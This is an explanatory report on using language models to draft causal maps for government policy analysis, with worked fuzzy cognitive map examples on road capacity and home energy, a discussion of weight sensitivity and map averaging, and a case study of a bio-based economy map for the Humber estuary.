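# Can language models build reliable causal maps for policy analysis?

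## Causal maps in government and what reliability requires

A causal map is a diagram of the factors in a problem, with arrows showing which factors influence which others. Governments use these maps to think through what a policy will do before they adopt it, and to work out afterwards what it did. For example, Britain's plans for net zero emissions raise the question of whether improving the build quality of homes will reduce buildings' energy use, and what else it will change. *Tools for climate policy* (Steenmans, 2022) describes a map relevant to this question. Policy Lab, a UK government unit that tries out new methods of policymaking, drew it with University College London and people from the building and industrial sectors.

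In the map's main chain, better build quality improves a building's fabric (its walls, floors and windows), which cuts the demand for heating and so lowers energy use. The fabric also affects indoor air quality, summer overheating and deaths from cold homes, which are not directly related to carbon. Part of the map is listed below. The signs follow the description above, and the weights are only illustrative.

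| Cause | Effect | Sign | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build quality | Building fabric | + | +0.8 |
| Building fabric | Heating demand | − | −0.6 |
| Heating demand | Energy use | + | +0.9 |
| Building fabric | Deaths from cold homes | − | −0.4 |

Each factor is a node, and each row is a link from a cause to an effect. The sign shows whether a rise in the cause raises the effect (+) or lowers it (−), not whether the effect is desirable. The minus on the last row, for example, is a good outcome. An analyst who ran mapping workshops on farming policy reported that participants often read plus and minus as desirable and undesirable. Signs multiply along a chain, so plus, minus, plus gives minus, which means that better build quality lowers energy use.

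The weight is a number assigned to the link, usually between −1 and +1. Some modellers read −0.6 as the strength of an effect and others as their confidence that the effect exists, which is a serious disagreement. Analysts can also disagree about the sign. Steenmans counts better indoor air as a benefit of better building fabric, so that link is positive. But an airtight house with poor ventilation has worse air, so another analyst could reasonably make the link negative.

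### Four kinds of map

The housing map also contains a loop. Lenders hesitate to fund energy efficiency measures until they have seen such measures cut bills. Households cannot pay for the measures without loans, so homes go unimproved and lenders see no savings. If lending starts, each round of improvements makes the next one easier to finance. The kinds of causal map relevant here differ mostly in whether they can represent a loop like this and whether they put numbers on the links.

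| Kind of map | Feedback loops | Numbers on links | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy cognitive map | Allowed | Weights | Rough what-if scenarios |
| Causal loop diagram | Allowed, and the focus | Signs only | Finding the loops that drive a system |
| Directed acyclic graph (DAG) | Forbidden | None needed | Deciding how to estimate an effect from data |
| Theory of change | Rare | None | Designing and evaluating one intervention |

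Barbrook-Johnson and Penn (2023), in *Seven methods for mapping systems*, call the fuzzy cognitive map "semi-quantitative". An analyst can raise "build quality", pass the change along the weighted links step by step and see where the other factors settle. The results are relative, so an analyst can compare a fall of 0.3 in energy use under one policy with a fall of 0.1 under another, but cannot convert either figure into kilowatt-hours. A causal loop diagram of the same system would show the lending loop prominently but give no numerical results, although modellers often build a full simulation from it.

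The DAG comes from statistics and has a different purpose. *Building causal models in pain research* explains that it shows which variables a researcher must adjust for to get an unbiased estimate of an effect. Suppose richer households buy better-built homes and also keep them warmer. Income then influences both the cause and the effect, so comparing good and bad homes without adjusting for income will understate the energy saved. The lending loop cannot go into a DAG as it stands, because no variable may cause itself. The analyst would have to date the variables, so that lending in one year affects building work in the next.

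*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains that a DAG yields predictions researchers can check. If build quality affects heating demand only through the fabric, and nothing else connects them, the two should be unrelated among homes whose fabric is equally good. Data that show otherwise count against the graph. Fuzzy cognitive maps are much harder to check this way because they include feedback and weights set by experts.

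A theory of change starts from the intervention and usually runs in one direction, from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to final impacts. For a building rule, that might mean an inspection budget, inspections, homes that meet the standard, lower bills and lower emissions. This format sets out the assumptions of the rule's designers well, but it has no obvious place for the banks.

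### Why governments draw maps, and what they cost

Mulgan (2026) argues in *Knowledge Twins* that every part of a government rests on some model of what causes what, whether or not anyone has written it down. A causal map is a way to write that model down. The Government Office for Science's *Systems thinking case study bank* collects accounts of fourteen projects by British civil and public servants, eight of which used causal loop maps. Volunteers supplied the accounts, so they show the range of uses but not how common the practice is.

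One of them dates from the years after the poll tax riots, when the Inland Revenue was preparing a new tax system for about nine million people. Staff who had worked on separate parts of the process met to draw causal loop diagrams of the whole. A consultant then turned the diagrams into a numerical model in a spreadsheet and used it for a cost-benefit analysis, which helped to justify a very large increase in the marketing budget. The department advertised on television for the first time. Errors in the diagrams could therefore have affected how public money was spent.

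Maps can also include factors that nobody measures well. The UK's Net Zero Strategy contains a map of the transition to electric vehicles. The Government Office for Science notes in *An introductory systems thinking toolkit for civil servants* that this map includes both the public's concern for the environment and the cost of charging infrastructure.

Building causal maps in workshops takes time. In 2018 the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) wanted a map of the farming system to help it design and evaluate policy after Britain left the European Union. It held a preliminary workshop, a full day in which teams drew four separate maps and linked them, and then several smaller meetings to check the results. Outside specialists helped run the process and redrew the maps in software. The case study bank lists the time and resources needed for workshops as a common barrier.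 In *It's time for the UK government to embrace systems mapping*, Barbrook-Johnson (2022) complained that government used mapping haphazardly at best. He wrote that for every analyst keen to do more, ten did not know where to start or could not fit an unfamiliar method in before a deadline.

The other traditional method, reading reports and noting every causal claim, is also slow. A program that can read them in minutes is appealing, and this has encouraged more ambitious plans. Mulgan wants every ministry to maintain a public "knowledge twin", a regularly updated account of what it thinks causes what, and expects these to rely heavily on language models.

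### How a language model drafts a map

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It splits the prompt into tokens, fragments a few characters long, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Suppose that after the words "Better building fabric lowers" the model gives "heating" a probability of 60%, "energy" 25% and everything else 15%. About four runs in ten will continue with something other than "heating". Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so two lists that differ here can end up with different factors and links. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens are picked. Lowering it reduces this variation, but not the variation caused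 by rewording the prompt or switching to another model.

White and Barbrook-Johnson (2025), in *Guidance on using large language models to extract cause-and-effect pairs from texts*, advise analysts to submit the same prompt several times in separate conversations to see how much the list of pairs varies. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, but later models also choose their words by sampling, so their lists can vary too.

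An analyst can get a map out of such a model in two ways. In text extraction, the analyst supplies a document, such as an evaluation of an insulation scheme, and asks for every causal claim in it, ideally with the sentence that supports each one. In direct querying, the analyst supplies no document and asks, for example, whether building fabric affects summer overheating, in which direction and how strongly. The model answers from what it learned in training. Covering every ordered pair of factors takes n × (n − 1) questions for n factors, which is 42 for the seven factors in the housing example and 380 for a map of twenty. A program can ask all 380, which would be impractical with a room of experts.

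The two methods have different weaknesses. Text extraction can miss a claim, misread it or add one that the document does not contain. A reader who carefully checks the map against the document can catch all three errors, but the map can be no better than the document. Direct querying can cover links that none of the analyst's reports discuss, and it may draw on far more literature than any workshop could. However, the analyst has no source text to check and cannot tell whether an answer reflects a body of good studies or a popular belief. White and Barbrook-Johnson avoid asking the model to suggest extra factors, partly because prejudice in the training data could end up in the map. The methods also overlap in practice, since a model reading a document may fill gaps from its training.

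### Validity, stability and auditability

Whether a government can rely on a causal map depends on the same three things for maps made in workshops and maps made by machines.

A causal map can be valid in two senses, because it can be faithful to its source documents and it can be true. Suppose a leaflet for landlords says "Blocking up air vents reduces damp." This is false, since blocked vents trap moisture and make damp worse. A model that extracts the leaflet's claims should still return a minus link from blocked vents to damp, even though the true link is a plus. Researchers can test fidelity with only the document and some careful readers, but to test truth they need outside evidence, such as trials, statistical studies or a model that is already somewhat trusted. The energy department's net zero team checked its own causal loop diagrams against existing government models, which is useful,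 though two models can share a mistake. A high fidelity score is evidence of truth only if the documents are sound, and policy documents contain plenty of hopeful causal claims.

A map is stable if it stays the same when the run, the wording of the prompt or the model changes. It can be stable in some respects and not in others. For example, ten runs might all include a negative link from fabric to heating demand, but with weights ranging from −0.3 to −0.9. That would be stable enough for a causal loop diagram, but the variation might change the forecast of a fuzzy cognitive map. Stability is also not evidence that the map is correct, since a model that has learned the leaflet's error could repeat it in every run.

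A causal map is auditable if an outsider can trace each link to its evidence and repeat the steps that produced it. Mulgan compares this to examining a politician's homework. Asking the model why it drew a link is not enough, because it generates the explanation by the same text prediction and the answer may be merely plausible. White and Barbrook-Johnson recommend that analysts keep a research diary, the full log of each conversation, and the raw output. Maps made in workshops can also be hard to audit, since a link on a flipchart may record only that the participants agreed, and without good notes no one can recover why.

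### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers who test extraction usually compare the machine's links with a reference list that people have made from the same text. Say the reference contains ten links. The model proposes eight, and six of those are on the list. Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of correct links that the model found, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. F1 combines them:

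F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. This keeps a model from scoring well just by proposing every possible link. A map with ten factors has 90 possible links, and a model that proposed all 90 would have perfect recall. If only 10 of those links were correct, its precision would be about 0.11. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.56, but F1 would be 0.20.

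The score depends a good deal on what counts as a match. If one of the six correct links has the wrong sign and the researcher counts it as an error, F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.56. A strict scorer may also reject "heat demand" where the reference has "heating demand". The people who wrote the reference can make mistakes too. The model loses points for finding a link they overlooked, even when the document plainly contains it, and gains points for a link that it and they both misread.

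## How a fuzzy cognitive map turns weighted links into a forecast

The fuzzy cognitive map developed from a tool for studying politicians. In *Structure of decision*, Axelrod (1976) used "cognitive maps" to diagram a decision maker's stated beliefs about a problem. He and his colleagues coded documents and interview answers into factors joined by arrows, each marked with a plus or a minus. A review of the book on the website of VVSOR (2020), the Dutch statistics and operations research society, notes the method's assumption that politicians judge a policy by its consequences, and in the end by the sum of all its effects.

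Signs alone are often not enough to work out that sum. Suppose a government widens a road. The extra capacity relieves congestion directly, but it also attracts traffic, which adds to congestion. A signed map shows a negative path and a positive path from capacity to congestion, but not which effect is larger.

In 1986 the engineer Bart Kosko replaced the signs with weights, which made the sum computable. He called the result a fuzzy cognitive map because a cause could now operate to a degree. Osoba and Kosko (2019) recall in *Beyond DAGs* that he extracted the first one by hand from a 1982 newspaper editorial by Henry Kissinger on peace in the Middle East. Its nodes included Islamic fundamentalism and the strength of the Lebanese government.

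### The weight matrix and the update rule

An analyst stores the map as a square table of weights, the weight matrix, with a row for each cause and a column for each effect. This is the matrix for an invented road map, which the rest of the section uses:

| Cause | Effect: capacity | Effect: traffic | Effect: congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Traffic | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
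| Congestion | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

The last row closes a loop, because congestion puts some drivers off. Each node also has a value, its activation, which changes from step to step by the update rule:

x_j(t+1) = f( Σ_i w_ij x_i(t) )

Here x_i(t) is the value of cause i at step t, and w_ij is the weight of the link from i to j. To update congestion, the analyst multiplies each weight in its column by the current value of that cause, adds up the products and applies a function f to the total. All the nodes update at once, then the process repeats.

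In this report, w_ij is the influence of i on j, but *Parameter analysis for sigmoid and hyperbolic transfer functions of fuzzy cognitive maps* (Koutsellis, Xexakis and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the influence of j on i. An analyst who moves a matrix between programs without checking the subscript order can reverse every arrow in the map.

The function f keeps the values within bounds. Without it, a strong loop could push them up forever. Three choices are common:

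| Function | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λx)) | 0 to 1 |
| Hyperbolic tangent (tanh) | (e^(λx) − e^(−λx)) ÷ (e^(λx) + e^(−λx)) | −1 to 1 |

The number λ sets how steep the curve is, and analysts usually leave it at 1. With tanh, a node that receives no input has the value 0, so a positive result means a rise and a negative result means a fall. With the sigmoid, the same node has the value 0.5, so the analyst also has to run the map without the policy and compare the two results.

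### Where a run ends

Most runs settle into either a fixed point, where every node keeps the same value from one step to the next, or a limit cycle, where the map repeats the same sequence of states indefinitely. A map can also keep changing without ever repeating a state. *Dynamics of Classical Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2024) warns that analysts tend to assume a fixed point even when none is guaranteed.

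Osoba and Kosko illustrate the limit cycle with a five-node map of dolphins and sharks, in which each node is either on or off. If the shark node is switched on for one step, the dolphins cluster and flee at the next. Then they tire, then they rest, and resting dolphins attract a shark, which returns the map to its first state. The forecast is this four-step cycle and doesn't include the number of sharks.

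They then model a shark that stays by holding its node on at every step, regardless of the links into it, which they call clamping. The dolphins now go through a different cycle of three steps and never rest.

Policy analysts also hold nodes at fixed values. A policy node such as road capacity often has no incoming links, so if the analyst sets it to 1 only at the start, tanh returns it to 0 at the next step and the effect dies away. Holding it at 1 represents a road that is widened and stays wide.

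### The road map, step by step

Capacity stays at 1, and traffic and congestion start at 0. With f = tanh and λ = 1, the first step is:

Traffic = tanh(0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 0) = tanh(0.5) = 0.462

Congestion = tanh(−0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) = tanh(−0.4) = −0.380

The second step uses these values:

Traffic = tanh(0.5 + 0.3 × 0.380) = tanh(0.614) = 0.547

Congestion = tanh(−0.4 + 0.6 × 0.462) = tanh(−0.123) = −0.122

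Now suppose a second analyst agrees with the whole map except for one weight. She thinks that new capacity has a "strong" effect on traffic, which she codes as 0.9, where the first analyst chose "medium" and 0.5. The two runs compare as follows:

| Step | Traffic (weight 0.5) | Congestion (weight 0.5) | Traffic (weight 0.9) | Congestion (weight 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.462 | −0.380 | 0.716 | −0.380 |
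| 2 | 0.547 | −0.122 | 0.767 | +0.030 |
| 3 | 0.490 | −0.072 | 0.712 | +0.060 |
| 4 | 0.479 | −0.105 | 0.707 | +0.027 |
| 5 | 0.487 | −0.112 | 0.712 | +0.024 |
| Settled | 0.487 | −0.107 | 0.712 | +0.027 |

The first analyst would tell the minister that widening the road cuts congestion, and the second that it makes congestion slightly worse. The two runs give the same value for congestion at step 1, because only the direct link from capacity has acted. They diverge at step 2, when the extra traffic starts to affect congestion.

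These values are relative, so −0.107 does not mean that delays fall by 10.7%, and a step does not represent a month or a year. *A revised cognitive mapping methodology for modeling and simulation* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2024) proposes reading each value as a change in a quantity rather than an amount. This is also the natural way to read the road-widening map, where 0 stands for the situation before the road was widened.

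### Which errors change the answer

The forecast reversed because the two paths to congestion nearly cancel. Ignoring f, the direct path contributes −0.4, while the path through traffic contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 in the first analyst's map and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in the second's. A moderate error in either path's contribution can therefore change the forecast's sign.

If a map has no loops and all its paths from policy to outcome have the same sign, wrong weights cannot reverse the direction of the forecast. The housing chain from build quality through fabric and heating demand to energy use is one example. Badly wrong weights would change the size of the forecast fall in energy use, but the map would still show a fall as long as the signs were right.

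A wrong weight is one of several mistakes that a person or a language model can make. The table shows what some of them do to the first analyst's map, always with capacity held at 1 and f = tanh:

| Error | Congestion settles near | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | |
| Capacity→traffic weighted 0.6 | −0.07 | Same direction, weaker |
| Capacity→traffic weighted 0.9 | +0.03 | Reversed |
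| Congestion→traffic missing | −0.12 | Almost none |
| Capacity→traffic missing | −0.33 | Same direction, three times too strong |
| Capacity→congestion missing | +0.24 | Reversed |
| Congestion→traffic given a plus | −0.14 | Same direction, a little stronger |
| Capacity→congestion given a plus | +0.53 | Reversed |
| Capacity→traffic turned round | −0.33 | Same direction, three times too strong |
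| Capacity→congestion turned round | +0.24 | Reversed |

An error's place in the map matters more than its type. Omitting the link from congestion back to traffic or giving it the wrong sign does little harm, because in this map the link can only damp or amplify a change in congestion that has already begun, not reverse it. An error on the direct link from capacity to congestion is far worse, because without that link nothing pulls congestion down.

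A reversed arrow can be harder to spot. Governments do build roads in response to traffic, so "traffic raises capacity" is a sensible link that a text might well contain. But the analyst is holding capacity at 1, so an arrow into capacity has no effect. With the link from capacity to traffic gone, the map forecasts three times as much relief as before.

This also means that we can't judge from a single accuracy score whether a map is good enough to run. A map missing the link from congestion to traffic has the same precision, recall and F1 as one missing the link from capacity to congestion, but only one of them leads to the wrong advice.

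### How the choice of f changes the result

Stakeholders usually supply the nodes and weights, while the analyst chooses f, often with little discussion. Koutsellis and colleagues point out that this choice can also decide the outcome. Here are the same two road maps under four settings. The sigmoid row gives the change from a run with capacity held at 0.

| Setting | Change in congestion (weight 0.5) | Change in congestion (weight 0.9) |
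|---|---|---|
| tanh, λ = 1 | −0.11 | +0.03 |
| Sigmoid, λ = 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| tanh, λ = 2 | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| tanh, λ = 1, each node also adds its own previous value | +0.59 | +0.69 |

With the sigmoid, both analysts now find that congestion falls. When λ is 1, the sigmoid's slope is at most a quarter, while the slope of tanh reaches 1. The sigmoid therefore shrinks a signal at least fourfold at each node, and the indirect path, through traffic, has one more node than the direct path. Doubling the steepness of tanh has the opposite effect, raising the value of traffic enough that the indirect path outweighs the direct one even with the "medium" weight.

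The last row uses a variant of the update rule called "modified Kosko", one of three rules that users can select in the Python package described in *FCMpy* (2021). Under this rule, each node carries its previous value forward, so small effects build up, and the map that forecast a modest fall now forecasts a large rise. Changing the rule can therefore reverse the advice even when the map stays the same.

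Steepness also affects whether the map settles. Koutsellis and colleagues give an easily checked condition based on the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A tanh map has exactly one fixed point if λ is below 1 divided by this norm, and a sigmoid map does if λ is below 4 divided by it. In the road map, held capacity only adds a constant, so the norm includes only the two links between traffic and congestion. It equals √(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.67, so with tanh the map has exactly one fixed point for any λ below about 1.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the road map still settles at λ = 2.

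When the steepness λ is large, f approaches a hard threshold, and nodes reach their limits or oscillate. *Convergence conditions for sigmoid based fuzzy general gray cognitive maps* (2026) reports the same tendency in an extended type of map, with fixed points at low λ and limit cycles at higher λ. If λ is close to zero, every node ends up with almost the same value and the analyst cannot rank them.

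If a map settles to the same fixed point from any starting values, an analyst who enters scenarios as starting values will get the same forecast for all of them. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes a test on 10,000 random maps of 2 to 20 nodes, each run from 100 different starting points. With the sigmoid at λ = 1, the usual default, every map reached a single fixed point from all 100. A map of European freshwater resources with 17 links behaved the same way and had settled after five steps.

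The review's conclusion that maps of this kind are useless for what-if questions seems too strong. When an analyst holds a policy node at a set value, it affects the map at every step, so different values can lead to different fixed points. With the sigmoid, the road map has one fixed point when capacity is held at 0 and another when it is held at 1. The warning applies to scenarios entered only as starting values, which is a good reason to ask how an analyst entered them.

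Koutsellis and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to run the map under several functions and trust only the patterns common to all of them. They instead propose calculating λ from the map itself so that f stays in its nearly straight middle part. The first approach is more informative for a policy team, because a conclusion like the one about congestion would fail the test and the team would know not to rely on it.

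### Averaging several experts' maps

Different experts draw different maps, and Kosko combines them by averaging their matrices. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) describe the current version of this method in *The Agentic Leash*. The combined map contains every node that appears in any expert's map. If an expert left a node out, the analyst adds a row and a column of zeros for it to that expert's matrix. The analyst then multiplies each matrix by its share, such as one half each for two experts, and adds the results.

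The average of several fuzzy cognitive maps is always another fuzzy cognitive map, whereas averaging directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) can fail. If one expert draws an arrow from capacity to traffic and another draws it from traffic to capacity, the average contains a loop and is no longer a DAG.

Osoba and Kosko cite another argument for averaging. If the experts are roughly a random sample, the average of their maps converges on the map of the whole population of experts as their number grows. That map can still be wrong, because it reflects what experts believe. If most road engineers underestimate how much traffic new roads attract, the average of a thousand engineers' maps will underestimate it too.

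Averaging the two road analysts' weights gives 0.7 for the link from capacity to traffic, and congestion settles near −0.03, a tiny improvement. A minister who saw only the combined map would not learn that the analysts disagreed about whether congestion would rise or fall.

Averaging loses more information when experts disagree on a sign, as they could over the link from building fabric to indoor air. If one expert gives the link +0.6 and another gives it −0.6, the average is 0, the same as if both had agreed that fabric has no effect on indoor air. The combined map therefore omits the most contested link, which may be the one that most needs research.

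The zeros for missing nodes cause a related problem. If one expert gives a link a weight of 0.8 and the other never thought of the factor, the average is 0.4, the same as if the second expert had considered the link and rejected it.

Differences in node names can also make two maps appear to disagree when they don't. In *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko describe a link from "loss of appetite" to fatigue with a weight of 0.8. After a language model reworded the text, the node became "appetite" and the weight became −0.8. The two links are equivalent, but an analyst who treated the nodes as one and averaged the weights would get zero.

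Kosko's original way to keep positive and negative weights from cancelling was to give every node an opposite, called a "dis-concept". The first expert's claim becomes a link of +0.6 from fabric to good indoor air, and the second's becomes a link of +0.6 from fabric to poor indoor air. After averaging, each link has a weight of 0.3 and both remain visible. However, this doubles the number of nodes and makes the matrix four times as large, which is hard to discuss in a workshop. A simpler precaution is to publish, next to each averaged weight, the range of the individual weights and the number of experts who gave each sign.

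Averaging can also produce behaviour that none of the original maps had. Panda and colleagues mixed maps that two language models had drawn from the same article, and the mixture had new limit cycles. They regard this as a gain in knowledge, and it may be, but nobody who contributed to the maps has endorsed the new cycles, so someone needs to check them against outside evidence.

### How accurate the weights need to be

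An analyst can work out in advance how wrong a weight can be before the advice changes. In the road map under tanh, the two paths balance and congestion stays the same when traffic reaches 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.667. This happens when the weight from capacity to traffic is about 0.80, since tanh(0.80) is about 0.667. So the first analyst's conclusion holds as long as this weight is below about 0.80 and everything else is right. If only one of the other weights is wrong, the conclusion holds until the weight from capacity to congestion weakens from −0.40 to about −0.28, or the weight from traffic to congestion rises from 0.60 to about 0.87.

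These margins apply when only one weight is wrong. If capacity→traffic is really 0.6 and capacity→congestion is really −0.3, each weight is off by only 0.1, but congestion rises to about +0.02 in the forecast. The map would give reliable advice only if several weights were accurate to within less than 0.1.

People may not be able to supply precise weights. Osoba and Kosko say experts are far more likely to agree on signs than on magnitudes, and the same expert may give different magnitudes on different days, so they often ask experts only for −1, 0 or +1. Rounding the weights this way in their map of conflict between the United States and China gave similar forecasts, so some maps tolerate crude weights. But rounding the two road maps makes them identical, which hides the analysts' disagreement.

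The accuracy a government needs therefore depends on the map and the question. If all the paths to an outcome point the same way, correct signs may be enough to predict which way it will move. Ranking two policies by the size of their effects also requires reasonable weights. Where strong paths oppose each other, as they do for road capacity, the map may not be able to predict the direction. A team can find this out by varying the weights before it spends money on refining them, whether they came from a workshop or a language model.

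None of this tests whether any link is true. The balance point of 0.80 depends only on the map, so it would be the same even if new roads attracted no traffic. Finding the real effect requires traffic counts from widened roads, and an analyst would still have to decide what weight should represent the measured increase. *Classic Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Are Not Universal Approximators* proves that standard maps cannot reproduce the behaviour of every system, however well their weights are chosen.

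Osoba and Kosko built the US–China map from a book by the political scientist Graham Allison and found that it led to warlike conflict in nearly 80% of input scenarios. That figure is the share of possible settings of the map's policy nodes that end in conflict, with every setting counted as equally likely. A reader could easily mistake it for the probability of war.

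## How experts and stakeholders build causal maps, and how far they agree

Imaginary analysts supplied the links and weights in the road map. In real projects, analysts get them from people by bringing a group together, interviewing people one at a time or reading what they have written. Each method produces a somewhat different map, and so does each group of people.

### A mapping workshop, step by step

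Most workshops begin with one outcome that everyone cares about. Steenmans describes how Policy Lab mapped carbon emissions from industrial clusters. The facilitators put emissions on an empty screen and asked what drives them, and participants named direct, indirect and negative emissions (carbon taken back out of the air). The group then asked what drives each of these, added items such as burning industrial waste, and worked outwards until they had a full map. Working backwards finds causes more easily than side effects, so a facilitator also has to ask what else each factor changes.

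Other workshops start with a list. Participants write down every factor they think is important, group similar ones and keep perhaps fifteen or twenty. They then draw the links that occur to them, since no group has time to discuss every possible link.

For each link, the group agrees on its sign and then its strength. Finally, to check the map, participants can run it and see whether the forecast surprises them, or the facilitator can show the map to people who did not draw it.

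In a mapping workshop, the people who talk most can decide much of the map. Public Policy Design's *From systems maps to system stories* (2025) describes how a team at Defra tried to prevent this in a workshop for 36 staff in 2023. With a professional games designer, the team printed 150 research findings on cards, which participants swapped, discussed and arranged into maps, taking turns to speak. One participant said that taking turns helped with the usual problem of some people talking more than others. The team then combined the maps and split the result into eight smaller ones, because a large map often makes sense only to the people who drew it.

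### Interviews and documents

People interviewed alone need not hold back views their peers might judge, and a facilitator can build a fuzzy cognitive map with one person in about an hour (Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues, *How to Combine Models?*, 2023). But the analyst then has to merge the maps, starting by making the names of the factors consistent. For *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* (2021), Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray interviewed 33 people about cod fishing in the western Baltic and let them choose their own factors. The researchers had to standardise the wording before they could compare the maps, and they sent each person a digital copy to check.

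When the source is a document, trained readers called coders mark its causal claims, usually following written guidelines. Two coders often work on the same text separately and then settle their differences. In *ClimateCause* (2026), a collection of causal claims from climate reports, the coders kept a link that only one of them had marked if the other had marked very similar links elsewhere or had left a comment expressing doubt about it. A third coder settled the remaining disagreements. This method treats many disagreements as oversights, which is often reasonable because the work is tiring, but it also makes the final list look more certain than the coders were.

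Causal Map, a company that makes mapping software, reports in *minimalist capture* that when most people describe what caused what, they seldom state how strong an influence is or even whether it is positive or negative. A person or language model that assigns weights from such descriptions is mostly guessing.

### How "strong" becomes a number

Workshop participants usually describe the strength of a causal link with a word, such as weak, medium or strong, and the analyst replaces it with a number. The simplest method is a fixed table. A more elaborate method treats each word as a range of numbers that fit it to different degrees. "Medium" might fit 0.5 perfectly, 0.35 and 0.65 half as well, and 0.2 and 0.8 not at all. If two experts say "medium" and one says "strong", the analyst adds up the three ranges and takes the balance point, which is somewhat above 0.5.

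Either way, the analyst chooses the scale, and the choice can matter. Suppose a group agrees on these descriptions for the road map:

| Link | Sign | Word | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity→traffic | + | Strong | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Traffic→congestion | + | Strong | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Capacity→congestion | − | Medium | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Congestion→traffic | − | Weak | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Scale A uses the midpoints of three equal bands between 0 and 1 (about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83), and scale B uses 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With tanh, λ = 1 and capacity held at 1, congestion settles near +0.06 on scale A and near −0.02 on scale B. Although the group agreed on every word, the road makes congestion worse on scale A and slightly better on scale B. An analyst can guard against this by publishing the scale and running the map on a second one.

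### What structured elicitation adds

The Delphi method is one of the stricter procedures researchers have developed for obtaining expert judgements. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, often over two or three rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of senior people and makes it easier for anyone to change their mind.

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, each expert privately writes down a range of plausible values for a quantity. A facilitator then shows the answers to the group and leads a discussion. Finally, the experts agree on the probabilities that an impartial observer would assign after hearing the discussion.

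The mathematician Roger Cooke's method tests experts by asking them to give ranges for several quantities that the analyst already knows. The analyst scores how often the true values fall where the experts said they would and how narrow the ranges are. The analyst then gives more weight to the high scorers' estimates on questions that nobody can answer yet, and may give poor scorers no weight.

Delphi suits causal maps because its questionnaires can cover any link. SHELF and Cooke's method are harder to apply because they were designed for quantities that can in principle be measured, such as how much traffic grows when a city adds 10% more road space. An expert's estimate of that growth can later be checked against traffic counts. A link weight of 0.6 has no unit, so there is no true value to check it against.

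In practice, teams tend to use lighter methods. In *Urinary tract infections in children*, clinicians and scientists from six specialties confirmed and corrected a draft diagram in moderated discussions. The team saw no need for a full Delphi protocol because many of the links were uncontroversial. *Reflection on modern methods* describes a single workshop at which patients, health workers, researchers and companies drew DAGs of online consultations in the English health service.

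Schuerkamp and colleagues found a procedure for pooling fuzzy maps in which participants rate one another's credibility. This gives more weight to people with good reputations, whereas Cooke's method weights experts by their demonstrated accuracy.

Many published diagrams do not report how they were built. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 diagrams, of which only 11 reported expert involvement and 50 did not specify any basis for their links.

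### The Humber exercise

The Humber estuary in north-east England has oil refineries, power stations, food factories and some of the country's busiest ports. Local industry groups hoped to develop a "bio-based economy" there, which would use crops and waste in place of fossil fuels. Penn, Knight and colleagues (2013) describe how they mapped it in *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map of the Establishment*. They spent a year getting to know companies and officials, interviewed eighteen people, and held a one-day workshop with eleven people from industry, local authorities and non-governmental organisations.

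The group started from the share of energy that comes from bio-based sources. It listed factors, agreed on 16, linked them and rated each link weak, medium or strong. Where people settled on a rating such as "strong/medium", the researchers used a value in between. Two factors had no incoming links and so drove the rest: the price of fossil fuels and international instability. Participants thought international instability would increase political and financial support for domestically produced energy.

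The researchers ran the map that afternoon with a linear rule, in which each factor's new value is the weighted sum of its inputs. They chose this rule because it is easy to explain. Bio-based energy and jobs came out high, and ecological sustainability came last. When the researchers reversed the effects of both drivers, bio-based energy dropped to last place. Participants generally said they would have expected these results, which shows only that the map matched their beliefs.

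To check the map, the researchers showed it to local environmental managers, only a few of whom had attended the workshop. The managers could add, delete or reweight links. They proposed a wide variety of new links, but none suggested removing one. People may find it easier to add to a finished map than to remove something, so the lack of deletions is only weak evidence that the existing links were correct.

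Most of the managers who responded wanted a link from international instability to fossil fuel prices. The researchers added it, and it barely changed the results. Land was more contentious. Participants in the first workshop had argued about it and settled on a map in which bio-based energy production makes crops and other raw materials more available, with no negative influences. The managers strongly questioned this, and many of them described two possible futures, so the researchers drew two maps of 19 factors each. In both, habitat rules and flood risk reduce the land available for development. In one, local farms grow the raw materials and compete with industry for land, while in the other, the materials are shipped in.

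The researchers kept the two maps separate instead of averaging them, which left the disagreement visible. They then ran each one with the linear rule and with a sigmoid, and did the same with the earlier maps. These are some of the results:

| Result | Linear | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of bio-based energy, first map | Highest | Highest |
| Rank of finance, first map | 13th | 3rd |
| Rank of land availability, first map | 14th | 10th |
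| Availability of raw materials after adding either land-use future | Falls or stays the same | Rises |

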